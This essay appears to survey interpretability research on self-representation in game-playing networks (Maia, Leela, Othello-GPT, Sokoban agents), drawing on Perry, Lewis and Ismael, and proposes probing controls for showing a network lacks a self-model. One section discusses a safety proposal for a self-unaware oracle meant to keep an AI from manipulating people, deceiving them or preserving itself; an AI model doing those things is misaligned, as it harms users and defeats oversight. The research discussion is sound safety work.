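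AlphaZero and Leela learn to match a search instead, and the same program plays both sides at about the same strength, so estimating the player's rating would hardly improve their predictions. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a new Leela network on even more uniform data, using only games from a single earlier run, played after that run's model had levelled off in strength.

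This reasoning removes the main reason to expect training to give such a network information about strength, though it doesn't prove that the network has none. The value head may be an exception, since an advantage is worth more to a player who can convert it, but in self-play that player is always about equally strong. For human games, the engine gets this information from its user. In notes on its settings, Lc0 (2023), the project behind Leela, advises users who want realistic estimates of the result to enter both players' ratings.

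### Changing the rating in a frozen network

Networks built to imitate people can also receive the player's rating as an input. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior (2020)* introduced Maia, an AlphaZero-style network whose policy head predicts the move a human made instead of the best move. Each original Maia model covered one range of ratings. Later versions use a single network for all ratings.

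In Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues built, a rating k enters as a mixture of two learned lists of 128 numbers:

**e**ₖ = γ**e**_weak + (1 − γ)**e**_strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000

A rating of 1500 is therefore 70% "weak" and 30% "strong". The network also receives the opponent's rating and the last seven positions. In a small version, adding the past positions raised its accuracy at predicting human moves from 54.0% to 55.4%, with most of the gain at low ratings. Past positions rarely change the best move, so they probably help by revealing something about the player that the rating doesn't capture, such as a plan or a weakness.

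Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used the rating input to find out where the network's computation happens at different skill levels. The study used a Maia-3 model with 23 million weights, which Litman left unchanged while running it at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. The model has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 attention heads in each. At every rating, Litman removed each head in turn and measured the change in the score the network gave to a particular move, before it converted the scores into probabilities. The average layer, weighted by the size of these changes, is the causal centre of mass:

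centre = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

Suppose the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 5 a total effect of 1. The centre is (6 + 5)/4 = 2.75. If the effect of layer 5 grows to 3, the centre moves to (6 + 15)/6 = 3.5, even though the effect of layer 2 has not changed.

Litman focused on forks in which one piece attacks the enemy king and queen at once. The main analysis kept the network's move constant by using only positions where the fork was its top choice at every rating.

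| Forking piece | Positions | Shift of the centre from 700 to 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | 0.52 layers deeper |
| Bishop | 243 | 0.55 layers deeper |
| Knight | 368 | 0.88 layers deeper |
| Rook | 238 | 0.52 layers deeper |

For all four pieces, the centre moved deeper with each of the 18 increases in rating. A second measure, the network depth at which a fork's score first passes 75% of its final value, also increased.

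The heads behave much as in the invented example. One head in layer 2 contributes roughly the same amount across ratings to forks by all four pieces. For knight forks, the contributions of a head in layer 5 and another in layer 7 grow four- to eightfold as the rating rises, and at a rating of 2500 they account for 30% of the total effect. The layer 5 head seems to connect valuable pieces to squares from which a knight could fork them. At higher ratings the network relies more on specialised later heads but still uses the earlier one.

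Part of the shift is unrelated to forks. In the same positions, the centre shifted by 0.22 to 0.29 layers for the best alternative move and by 0.21 to 0.32 for blunders, even though both became less probable as the rating rose. So the shift doesn't simply reflect growing confidence in a good move.

Litman compares the result with a finding that human experts plan further ahead than weaker players. But a deeper layer is a later stage of computation, not a later move in the game. Litman's puzzle results also give the comparison little support. The solutions to mates in one, two and three shifted by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.12 layers more, respectively, than the best alternative move in the same position, with overlapping margins of error. If a higher rating mainly made the network calculate longer lines, the solutions to longer mates should have shifted more. The main measure also covers only attention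 heads, so it could miss changes in the feed-forward blocks.

### Whose strength the rating describes

When Maia plays badly at a low rating, it may not encode the facts it needs, or it may encode them but not act on them. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in Maia-2, the previous version. They collected more than a million positions in which the network blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones.

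They trained probes for 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and accuracy for each fact varied by only about half a percentage point across ratings. Probes trained at one rating were nearly as accurate at the others.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A final layer trained only on activations from the highest rating setting still reached 80.0% at the low ones. The activations at low ratings therefore contain enough information to choose much stronger moves.

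The researchers retrained a separate layer for each of 71 concepts, using positions in which the best move dealt with that concept. On positions involving other concepts, these layers usually did worse than the original. Retraining had partly taught them what kind of move to choose, so the result doesn't mean that a complete strong player was present despite the low rating. The 172 facts concern only the current board, so the study doesn't show whether a low rating affects the representation of future moves.

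Even so, the rating input seems to describe the player being imitated. At its lowest setting, Maia-2 makes a weak player's moves while its activations still encode much of what a strong player would need, so the rating would be a poor description of what the network itself can do. The same is true of Karvonen's model, since the skill vector more than doubled its win rate after random openings without changing its weights.

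The distinction is less clear when the model plays a game itself. Against Stockfish, Karvonen's model makes half the moves in the text, so its estimate of the player's strength depends partly on its own earlier moves and affects its next move. But the text looks the same whoever made the moves, and Karvonen's results give no sign that the model distinguishes its own moves from a human's.

Opponents on Lichess usually have similar ratings, so the skill vector could describe the standard of the whole game rather than one player's strength. Games between a strong and a weak player would help settle this, because an estimate of the strength of the player to move should change with every turn.

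### Mine and theirs in Othello

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the sequence of squares played, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

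Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer, were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The researchers inferred that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels, which raised the accuracy of linear probes from about 75% to 99.6%. Their probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

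A little algebra explains the difference. Let s be 1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then s × p, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe that could read both s and p would compute

score = a·s + b·p + c

and would need a positive score for black discs and a negative one for white. The two cases with a black disc score a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c. The two cases with a white disc score a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also add up to 2c. The first total would have to be positive and the second negative, so no choice of weights works. A nonlinear probe can compute the product.

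The 75% fits this explanation. About 53% of the squares are empty, so a probe that identified all of them and guessed the colour of every disc would be correct on about 76% of squares.

The network also uses this coding. Nanda and colleagues pushed its activations in the "mine" or "yours" direction to change the owner of a disc, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. It made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. They also found attention heads that draw only on one side's earlier moves and switch sides every turn.

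According to Nanda in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the model learned this coding because it plays both black and white moves. Both players follow the same rules, so a network that labels discs as the current player's or the opponent's can use one procedure for both, while a network that labels them by colour would also need to track whose turn it is. Karvonen used the same labels for chess pieces, with separate probes for White's and Black's turns, and recovered the contents of 99.6% of squares.

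"Mine" in Othello-GPT means only that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. After each move, discs that stay the same colour switch between "mine" and "yours". The labels therefore don't identify one player throughout the game.

Nanda and colleagues warn that categories that seem natural to human researchers, in this case black and white, can be the wrong ones for a linear probe. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later found that seven language models learned the layout of the Othello board, so the linear probe's original failure was not a sign that such models don't learn it.

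### Leela's built-in point of view

Othello-GPT had to learn to separate the two sides, but Leela's designers built the separation into the input. Jenner and colleagues explain that the program marks each piece as the player's or the opponent's and rotates the board so that the player to move is always on the same side. The network therefore doesn't have to learn that White and Black follow the same rules. A probe for "mine" and "theirs" would succeed even on Leela's raw input, so its success in a later layer would not show that training had produced a point of view.

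The input contains little direct information about colour. In the format that Monroe and colleagues describe, a single value indicates whether Black is to move. They found that adding this and other extra information to the piece positions made no noticeable difference to performance. Apart from such details, a position with White to move and the same position with the colours reversed give the network the same input.

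The two networks also differ in how long they keep one point of view. Othello-GPT's labels switch after every move in the text. Leela processes one position at a time, and its input labels stay fixed for that position, even if it represents several future moves. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, the knight and the rook are both the player's pieces, and the pawn that captures between their moves is the opponent's. But when Leela plays against itself, it receives the board from each side in turn, so the label "player" switches between White and Black throughout the game.

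## Is representing one's own future actions a form of self-representation?

Leela and the Sokoban agents both use information about moves they haven't made yet. Philosophers have long disagreed about what would make such information also about the system that has it. One view is that a plan is always about the planner. The philosopher John Perry's work suggests that a plan can concern the planner without representing the planner. Others hold that a system represents itself only if its model of the world includes itself or it describes its own properties.

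The answer affects whether these networks have self-models. A self-model has to represent a system's own properties or dispositions, and one of Leela's dispositions is to play the rook to h4 after the knight sacrifice and the reply. Leela has a small self-model if the activations on h4 represent that disposition, but it may have none if they represent only a strong move.

### Why a plan might be about the planner

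A calendar entry for "dentist, 3 pm" is about the calendar's owner, even though it doesn't name them, because the owner uses it to decide where to be at three. One could say that the Sokoban agent's map of future pushes is about the agent in the same way. On a common view, what a state represents depends on what it tracks and what the system uses it for, and the map fits both criteria well. Bush and colleagues' probes recovered labels defined by what this particular agent went on to do, including its mistakes. When the researchers rewrote the map, the agent changed its route.

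This may make self-representation too easy to achieve. The signal from a thermostat to a boiler also tracks and guides what the heating will do. A defender can answer that a plan has to stand in for actions well in the future, and that the system must be able to revise it before acting. The thermostat's signal meets neither condition, but the map meets both, since it covers pushes dozens of steps ahead and the network revises routes that fail.

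A recipe is a harder case because it is about the dish, even though it predicts what the cook will do with the eggs and changing it changes what the cook does. The Sokoban map may likewise predict the agent's pushes only because the agent follows it. Showing that the map tracks and guides the pushes therefore doesn't settle whether it is more like the calendar or the recipe.

### Thoughts that concern the thinker without representing them

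In "The Problem of the Essential Indexical" (1979), Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, and then realising that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that someone was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he came to think "I am making a mess". No description can replace that "I". Ball explains in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts* that Perry could have believed that John Perry was making a mess, or have seen a man in a mirror and believed it of him, without realising that he was that man.

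David Lewis gave a purer case the same year in "Attitudes *De Dicto* and *De Se*". Two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Call the world w and the gods g₁ and g₂. Each god knows that w is the actual world but can't tell whether his own situation is

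(w, g₁) or (w, g₂)

Lewis concluded that the content of a belief is a set of pairs, each consisting of a world and an individual in it, rather than a set of worlds. On this account, to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, even if the property is only living in a world with distant stars. All beliefs are therefore self-locating, so the account can't separate networks that represent themselves from networks that don't. But it shows how a state can be about its owner without containing a symbol for the owner, because the individual in the pair is whoever is in the state.

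Perry developed a similar idea in "Thought without Representation" (1986). He imagines the Z-landers, who never leave Z-land or hear about the weather anywhere else. When they see rain, they think "it's raining" and take an umbrella. Rain in Z-land makes the thought true, but no part of the thought stands for Z-land. Perry says the thought "concerns" Z-land. The Z-landers don't need to represent the place, because the rain they see always falls where they are about to walk. Someone who travels, or who asks about the weather by telephone, needs a way to represent places, because the place can vary.

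Perry holds that the most basic self-knowledge works in the same way. A person who ducks when a ball comes towards them doesn't have to work out whose head is in danger, because the eyes that see the ball and the neck that moves belong to the same person. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, describes a soldier who performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory. The soldier could read about the hero without realising that he was reading about himself, but he would still duck if a ball came towards him. Perry distinguishes this primitive self-knowledge from having a self-notion, an idea of oneself to which new information can attach.

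Leela's situation is like Z-land. Its input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, and its policy head always scores that player's moves. The rook's arrival on h4 concerns that player, but the network doesn't need anything that stands for the player, because the player's place in the input never changes. For networks that imitate humans, by contrast, playing strength varies as places do for a traveller, so they need to represent it. (This shows only what a network needs. Training can also produce representations that serve no purpose.)

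### Appearing in one's own picture

Christopher Peacocke, in *The Mirror of the World* (2014), distinguishes creatures that perceive an objective world without representing themselves in it from creatures that also represent themselves as things in it. The second kind doesn't need a concept of "I" and could instead have something more like a mental map with its own position on it. Some philosophers doubt that this level exists between having no self-representation and having a concept of "I". They hold that a creature without concepts has experiences that concern it but do not refer to it.

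Jenann Ismael also uses maps, in *The Situated Self* (2007). A map doesn't help travellers who can't find themselves on it. A system that carries a map can mark its position, move the mark as it travels, and use the map to steer. Thomas Metzinger sets a more demanding standard in *Being No One* (2003), where a self-model is a system's representation of itself as a whole. In *The Ego Tunnel* (2009), Metzinger discusses a four-legged robot that builds a model of its body's shape from sensor readings as it moves. After losing part of a leg, it revises the model and finds a new way to walk.

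None of these accounts requires a component that is the self. Metzinger denies that selves exist and says there are only self-models. In *On Being Someone*, Ismael discusses the worry that a close look at the brain reveals nothing that plays the role of the self as agent. The lack of such a component in a network therefore wouldn't distinguish it from a person, and the question is whether anything in the network represents the network.

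By this standard, Leela's look-ahead is not self-representation, because it represents pieces, such as the rook on h4, and none of the pieces is Leela. The Sokoban agent comes closer because it controls a figure that stands among the boxes and walls. The network also uses the figure's position, since it moves the figure in the direction planned for the square it is on.

So the network's map has something like Ismael's mark on it. But the input gives the figure's location, and there is only ever one figure. The network never has to identify the figure it controls, because the connection is fixed in the weights. It represents where the figure is but leaves implicit that the figure is its own, just as the Z-landers leave Z-land implicit.

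Representing a future action as one's own also involves identity over time, which Ismael's *Me Again* (2010) treats as a special problem for thought about the self. Someone who plans to play the rook move later assumes that they will be the one playing it. Leela processes each position from scratch, so a new run of the same weights will choose the rook move, with nothing carried over from the run that chose the sacrifice. Another engine could take over between the two moves, and the represented line would be no worse. The Sokoban agent's plan does persist in its memory from one action to the next, but nobody has shown that the network represents the later agent as the same agent.

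### Predicting a move and intending it

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), contrasts "I am going to be sick", which is normally a prediction, with "I am going to take a walk", which normally expresses an intention. Both are about the speaker's future, but they can be wrong in different ways. Anscombe imagines a man buying what is on his shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say "butter" but the man buys margarine, the detective should correct his list, whereas the man's mistake is in what he bought.

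The Sokoban map works more like the shopper's list. Training changed the weights only to increase reward, and never scored the map on how accurately it forecast the agent's behaviour. When researchers edited the map, the agent's behaviour changed to match. But the map also responds to events, since the network erases arrows the agent has followed and draws new routes when the situation changes. Ruth Millikan's "Pushmi-Pullyu Representations" (1995) discusses states that both describe the world and direct action, and the map may be one of them.

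This makes it less likely that the map refers to the agent, because a plan has less need to specify whose it is the more it works like an intention. A shopping list can contain just the word "butter", because only the person holding it will act on it. The detective's record has to be about a particular shopper, because the detective could have followed someone else.

The output of AlphaZero's policy head looks more like a prediction, because the head learns to predict the choices of the search program it belongs to. The Leela network in the look-ahead studies learned from an earlier model's games, so it predicted another program's choices. The training formula is the same in both cases, and the target contains no information about whether the choices are the network's own.

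In *The Covenant of Reason* (1997), Isaac Levi argues that deliberation crowds out prediction. Roughly, if an agent is certain that it will choose rationally and already knows which option is best, it must give the other options a probability of zero. Those options are then no longer open to it, so it has nothing left to decide. Other decision theorists, including Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002), dispute this. Even so, Levi's argument helps explain why Leela's move probabilities are not a forecast of its present choice. They determine that choice, so the network isn't estimating it from evidence about itself.

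Levi's argument covers only the options an agent is choosing between now. A player can deliberate about the sacrifice and still predict whether they will find the rook move afterwards. This question doesn't arise for a perfect player. Antikythera's *Other Minds*, a chapter of a book on intelligence, explains that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can carry out long strategies without a self or memory because the best move depends only on the board and the rules.

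For a player who makes mistakes, it also depends on the player. Suppose a sacrifice wins if the player finds the follow-up and loses otherwise, while a quiet move leads to a win 70% of the time. If q is the probability that the player will find the follow-up, the sacrifice is the better choice only when

q > 0.7

A player with a q of 0.6 should play the quiet move, even though the best line begins with the sacrifice. A self-model would help a chess network in such cases, but a network whose strength hardly changes can do without one. The value head learns from the results of games the program actually played, so the weights can reflect how well the program usually handles such positions without any activation that represents its skill.

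### Finding out which figure is one's own

De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues built video games in which players can't tell from the screen which of several figures they control. They start from a proposal that a minimal self has two parts: a representation of one's body at a particular time and place, and the recognition of that body as the agent. Like Lewis's gods, players of these games can see the whole world but don't know their own place in it.

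Unlike the gods, the player can find out by acting. Suppose there are four figures, one of which obeys the keys while the others each move in one of four directions at random. After n key presses, the expected number of wrong figures that have matched every press by chance is

3 × (1/4)ⁿ

That is 0.75 after one press, 0.19 after two and 0.05 after three, so a player who keeps track will usually have the answer within three presses.

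In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), De Freitas and colleagues report that their 124 human players were nearly optimal at working out which figure they controlled. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms were far from optimal, although they learn much more complex video games very well. One likely reason is that in an ordinary game, an algorithm can learn to link the controls to a figure's appearance, so it never has to find out which figure it controls. The result leaves open whether such networks could learn to do this, but it shows that success at a game with a figure on the screen is poor evidence that a network can identify itself.

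Laurie Paul, one of De Freitas's co-authors, calls this the avatar problem. In the talk *The computational self*, Paul proposes that people centre on themselves in the real world much as they do on a character in a first-person game. A network could perhaps solve the problem just by finding the figure whose movements match its outputs. That would count as self-location, but it would be far less than Metzinger's model of the whole system.

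More recently, *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general-purpose models that take in images and text. Each model controlled a body in a simulated room and had to go to the cube that matched the body's colour, which it could learn only from a mirror. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded most often, in 91% of episodes. When the room also contained one to six other agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 71%.

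The scores with other agents are hard to interpret. Another agent could have the same colour, so a model could pick the right cube after mistaking that agent's reflection for its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 43% in the easier task without other agents, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose correctly 52% of the time when there was no mirror. The reported errors of around 10 percentage points suggest only about 20 episodes per test. Claude's success also depended heavily on the instructions. Its score fell from 91% to 14% when they named a wrong colour for its body, although it saw the mirror in every episode. Ziliotto and colleagues present the task as a test of a practical ability, not of self-awareness.

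### Grades of self-representation

The philosophers' standards, together with the cases from game-playing networks, suggest several grades of self-representation:

- A point of view built into the format means that the system encodes things relative to whoever is acting, for example as "mine" and "theirs".
- A representation of the system's own future acts covers what it will do, or would do if a certain situation arose.
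- A representation of its own location places the system, or the body it controls, among other objects.
- A representation of its own abilities and limits covers such things as how strong it is or which positions it handles badly.
- A representation of its own computation covers what is happening inside it, such as whether a plan is complete.

These don't form a sequence in which each depends on the one before. A network could estimate its own strength without having a location, and Leela has a point of view but no body.

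| Grade | Case | Is the evidence causal? | Whose state or act is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point of view | Leela's input | Not needed, since designers built it in | The player to move |
| Point of view | "Mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT | Yes | The player to move, so it switches every turn |
| Future acts | AlphaZero's mate threat | No, only decodable | The opponent, and no particular move |
| Future acts | Leela's third move in solved puzzles | Yes for the square, but nobody has swapped in another move | The player to move |
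| Future acts | Leela's fifth and seventh moves | Yes for the fifth, weak for the seventh | The player to move |
| Future acts | Leela's unplayed and alternative lines | Yes | The player to move, if the line were played |
| Future acts | IMPALA's later actions in Sokoban | No, activations only help prediction | Unclear |
| Future acts | Box routes in Sokoban | Yes, and strong in hard levels | Boxes, with the pusher implied |
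| Future acts | Agent routes in Sokoban | Yes, mainly when the agent is only walking | The figure the network controls |
| Location | The agent's square in Sokoban | Yes for the action marked there | The figure, which the input marks |
| Location | Self-finding games | Behavioural only | The figure the player controls |
| Location | The mirror task | Behavioural, with and without the mirror | The model's simulated body |
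| Abilities | The rating in Karvonen's chess model | Yes | The player in the text |
| Abilities | The rating in Maia | Yes, through the input | The human it imitates |
| Abilities | Playing strength in the value heads of AlphaZero and Leela | No test | The program, but possibly fixed in the weights |
| Computation | Pacing in Sokoban | Yes for extra time, no for monitoring | The network, if it monitors its plan at all |

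The table contains plenty of causal evidence, but little of it concerns a state that describes the network itself. The clearest representations of ability are the ratings, which describe someone other than the network. There is little or no evidence for the grades closest to a self-model, which cover the network's own abilities and its own computation.

### Plans without a planner

The Sokoban network forms box routes even on a board with no agent. Of the results, this is the hardest to square with the view that plans are about the planner. Bush and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the network's search aims to connect boxes with targets, a goal defined without reference to the agent. The calendar comparison offers a defence of the view. A dentist's appointment is still about the calendar's owner if the owner dies before it, because an entry's meaning depends on its normal use. Likewise,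 the routes could be about an agent that happens to be missing.

That defence explains how the routes could be about the agent, but it gives no reason to think that any part of them represents it. The network can produce the routes from boxes, walls and targets alone. When the agent is on the board, it does affect the routes, as a body that has to get behind boxes. Perry's account fits both observations, because the routes concern whoever will push the boxes, and the network represents the agent separately when it is present.

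Leela represents some lines that it doesn't play, which is a problem for the idea that look-ahead tracks what the system will do. At most, these lines track what it would do. In the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues chose, Leela would have played the later moves correctly, so the risk of misplaying them was not a good reason to avoid the sacrifice. Leela should have played the winning move if it had used an accurate prediction of its later moves and an accurate view of where they led, but it may have lacked either one.

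These lines are more like the options an agent has before it chooses, and they are not intentions in Anscombe's sense either. In Cruz's puzzles with two promising first moves, the follow-ups to both affect the output, but no player can intend to play two incompatible lines. An option can be open to anyone, and the best follow-up to a sacrifice is the same whoever plays it.

In hard Sokoban levels, changing a box's represented route redirects the agent much more often than changing the agent's own. If steering depended mainly on a representation of the agent's future, we would expect the opposite. The network seems to plan mainly around the boxes' routes and fit the agent's moves to them.

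The agent's own routes still matter when it walks without pushing a box, so the network represents where the figure it controls will go and uses this to move the figure. By Peacocke's and Ismael's standards, this counts as representing the system's future location, if one accepts that the fixed link between network and figure is enough to make the figure the network's own. For the box routes and Leela's future moves, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that these representations concern the system.

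### Does pacing show self-monitoring?

The Sokoban agent tends to walk in circles while its plan is still poor. This behavior, called pacing, is the best candidate for a representation of the network's own computation. The natural interpretation is that the network detects that its plan is unfinished and circles to get more time to compute.

Training does reward waiting at the right moments. Each step costs 0.1 points and finishing the level earns 10. Counting only that bonus and ignoring the discount on later rewards, waiting for six steps pays off if it raises the chance of finishing by more than

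(6 × 0.1) / 10 = 6 percentage points

Waiting can save an agent from losing a level when it is about to trap a box, but once its plan is complete, waiting can only lower its score. An agent that waits only when it needs to will therefore score better than one that always or never waits. Taufeeque and colleagues found that late in training, forced waiting gradually became less useful on medium levels. They speculate that the network had developed better heuristics for when to think.

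An agent can wait for its plan to settle without monitoring the plan. Directions compete in the map, and the agent takes whichever action scores highest. In an invented example, a step to the left at first scores 1.2 and two competing pushes score 1.0 and 0.9, so the agent steps left. A few ticks later, one push has suppressed the other, their scores are 1.9 and 0.1, and the agent pushes. It has waited for its plan to settle, but none of these numbers measures how complete the plan is.

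This simpler account also explains why the agent waits longer on harder levels, where the competition between directions takes longer to settle. It fits another observation by Taufeeque and colleagues, that once a level has become impossible to solve, the agent walks in cycles until time runs out. More computation can't help at that point, so the cycles don't serve to improve a plan, but they are what one would expect if the agent walks whenever no push stands out. The observation doesn't rule out monitoring, because every move carries the same penalty and the agent has no better option.

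The behavior of agents penalized less for doing nothing is harder to explain as mere wandering, because many of them replaced some of their cycles with deliberate inaction. But training could have taught them to do nothing whenever no push had a high score. The state of the plan would then trigger the inaction, without a second state that represents the plan.

A signal would be evidence of monitoring if it tracked how complete the plan is across many levels, and if raising it without changing the plan made the agent wait. Taufeeque and colleagues' probe for pacing did poorly, which is weak evidence against such a signal. But the probe looked for cycles, and a plan can also be unfinished while the agent is walking somewhere useful.

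## How probing could show that a network has no self-model

None of the studies of Leela or the Sokoban agents was designed to show that a network has no self-model. Showing this would take a different kind of experiment, and at least one AI safety proposal depends on the result.

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Steven Byrnes suggested building an AI system whose model of the world contains no concept of "me". The system would learn by predicting missing pieces of data, such as text from the internet. People would use it as an oracle, asking it questions and acting on the answers themselves. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from news stories that an AI project was using that computer, but it would not represent the project as itself. Byrnes argued that such a system could not manipulate people, deceive them or try to preserve itself.

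Byrnes calls a system self-unaware if its world model gives no special status to the system, its parts or its effects. Byrnes counted ordinary reinforcement learning agents as self-aware because their models represent their own actions. The Sokoban results cast doubt on this as a general rule, because that agent plans routes for boxes without needing to represent who will push them. Byrnes at first considered an idealised program that searches for the best way to predict the internet clearly self-unaware, but later corrected this because the relevant question is whether the predictor the program finds is self-unaware, which is much less obvious.

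So the way a system learns doesn't tell us whether it has a self-model. Byrnes hoped rigorous verification would be possible, but one commenter did not see how anyone could tell in advance. Byrnes soon replaced the proposal with a revised one, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, and later added a note there about no longer being excited by the direction. Anyone who wants to claim that a network has no self-model still needs a way to verify it.

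### What a failed probe leaves open

The obvious test is to train a probe for some fact about the network, but a failure shows only that one class of probe did not find one label in one format. Bush and colleagues found a map of the network's plan in its activations, but almost no timed list of the actions in that plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found no separate values for different plans, but they looked for them by eye in the predictions of one-square probes.

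Their probe for pacing is closer to a test for a self-model, because it asks whether the network represents something about its own behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues took its low F1 score as a sign that the network does not represent whether it is in a cycle. But the score of their baseline, which always answers yes, shows how rare cycles were in the data. If a share p of the steps belong to cycles, always answering yes has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

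F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

The baseline's score of 12.8% means that p is about 6.8%, or one step in 15. The probe's data also excluded the first five steps of every episode, which is when most cycles on medium levels begin. The probe therefore had few examples of pacing, and hardly any from the period when it is most common, yet it still scored more than twice the baseline. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the network has no such representation.

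### Facts that never change

Probing cannot show whether a network represents a fact about itself that is the same for every input. A probe learns by contrasting inputs for which a label is true with inputs for which it is false, but Leela has 15 layers whatever position it evaluates, and the Sokoban agent makes three ticks before every action. If researchers label every position "15 layers", the probe can set all its weights to zero and get the right answer every time from its constant term, even on a random network.

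The network might still represent such a fact, perhaps in its weights or with an activation that has the same value on every input. Much of what people would include in a self-model is constant, such as which figure on the screen the system controls or roughly how strong it is.

Training one probe on many networks with different numbers of layers would make the label vary. But each network arranges its activations in its own way, so a probe trained on some networks would probably not work on others. Probing can therefore test only for facts that vary within one network, or that researchers can make vary.

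### Choosing a fact to test

The claim that a network has no self-model has to be narrow enough to test. A network's representation of its own abilities and limits is a good grade of self-representation to test because researchers can produce many labels for it.

For a chess network, the label could record whether its top move is a mistake. Researchers would run the policy network on many positions and check its top move in each one with a strong engine. They might count a move as a mistake if it lowers the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

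Researchers could test how well the Sokoban agent plays when its ticks are cut. They would run it on every level with its usual three ticks per action and again with two, and record whether it still solved the level. The number of ticks is normally constant, but how much the agent depends on the third one varies from level to level. If the agent failed on almost every level with two ticks, or on almost none, they would have to try a different cut.

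Both labels mix facts about the network with facts about the puzzle. Most networks make mistakes in hard positions, so a probe could succeed by detecting difficulty. To reduce this problem, researchers could pair each mistake with a correct move from a similarly difficult position, measuring difficulty, for example, by how long a search program needs to find the best move. With equal numbers of mistakes and correct moves, random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

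The network's confidence is harder to control for. A policy head tends to give its top move a lower probability in positions where the right choice is less clear, so this probability helps predict mistakes. One could call it a primitive estimate of the network's own reliability, or just a measure of how close the alternatives are. Pairing positions with similar top-move probabilities removes this signal but assumes that it isn't a self-model, so it would be best to report results with and without the pairing.

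### Raw boards, random networks and random labels

With external search off and no randomness in choosing moves, a chess network always plays the same move in the same position, so its mistakes depend only on the board. A powerful enough probe could learn to predict them from the board alone, which is why the usual comparisons with the raw board and a random network matter here too. If the probe predicts mistakes just as well from these, the network's own activations make its mistakes no easier to predict.

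Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, added a check on the probe itself. They used ELMo, a language model that turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context. Their probes used these numbers to predict which of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or verb, each word had. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

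| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have got most of its score by memorising. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

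High accuracy on a control task, in which a probe is trained on random labels, makes a negative result more credible, even though it weakens a positive one. If a probe can learn random labels from a network's activations but can't learn to predict the network's mistakes, the failure is less likely to be because the probe was too small or badly trained.

The random labels still need careful design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that in Hewitt and Liang's control task a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb, while in English it can be either. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes that task a poor match for the real one.

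*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to a case with no word types. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position to test whether the probe has learned anything besides position. All 50 main probes did better than this second control.

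Chess researchers could similarly give each opening a random label to test the probe's capacity. They could also shuffle the mistake labels among positions of equal difficulty to see how the method scores when there is nothing to find. If a probe scored well above 50% on the shuffled labels, the procedure would have a flaw, such as positions from the same game appearing in both the training and test data.

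### A second network of equal strength

These controls don't distinguish mistakes specific to this network from mistakes that any network of its strength would make. To do so, researchers can train a second network, B, to the same strength as the network under study, A, and use the activations of each to predict the mistakes of both. If A's activations contain no privileged information about A, B's activations should predict A's mistakes as well as A's do.

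The probes on B also need to know A's chosen move and its probability, since A's activations contain these anyway. Invented figures show how the comparison works:

| Source of the activations | A's mistakes | B's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 64% | 60% |
| Network B | 61% | 63% |

The average advantage of a network's own activations is

½ × [(64 + 63) − (60 + 61)] = 3 percentage points

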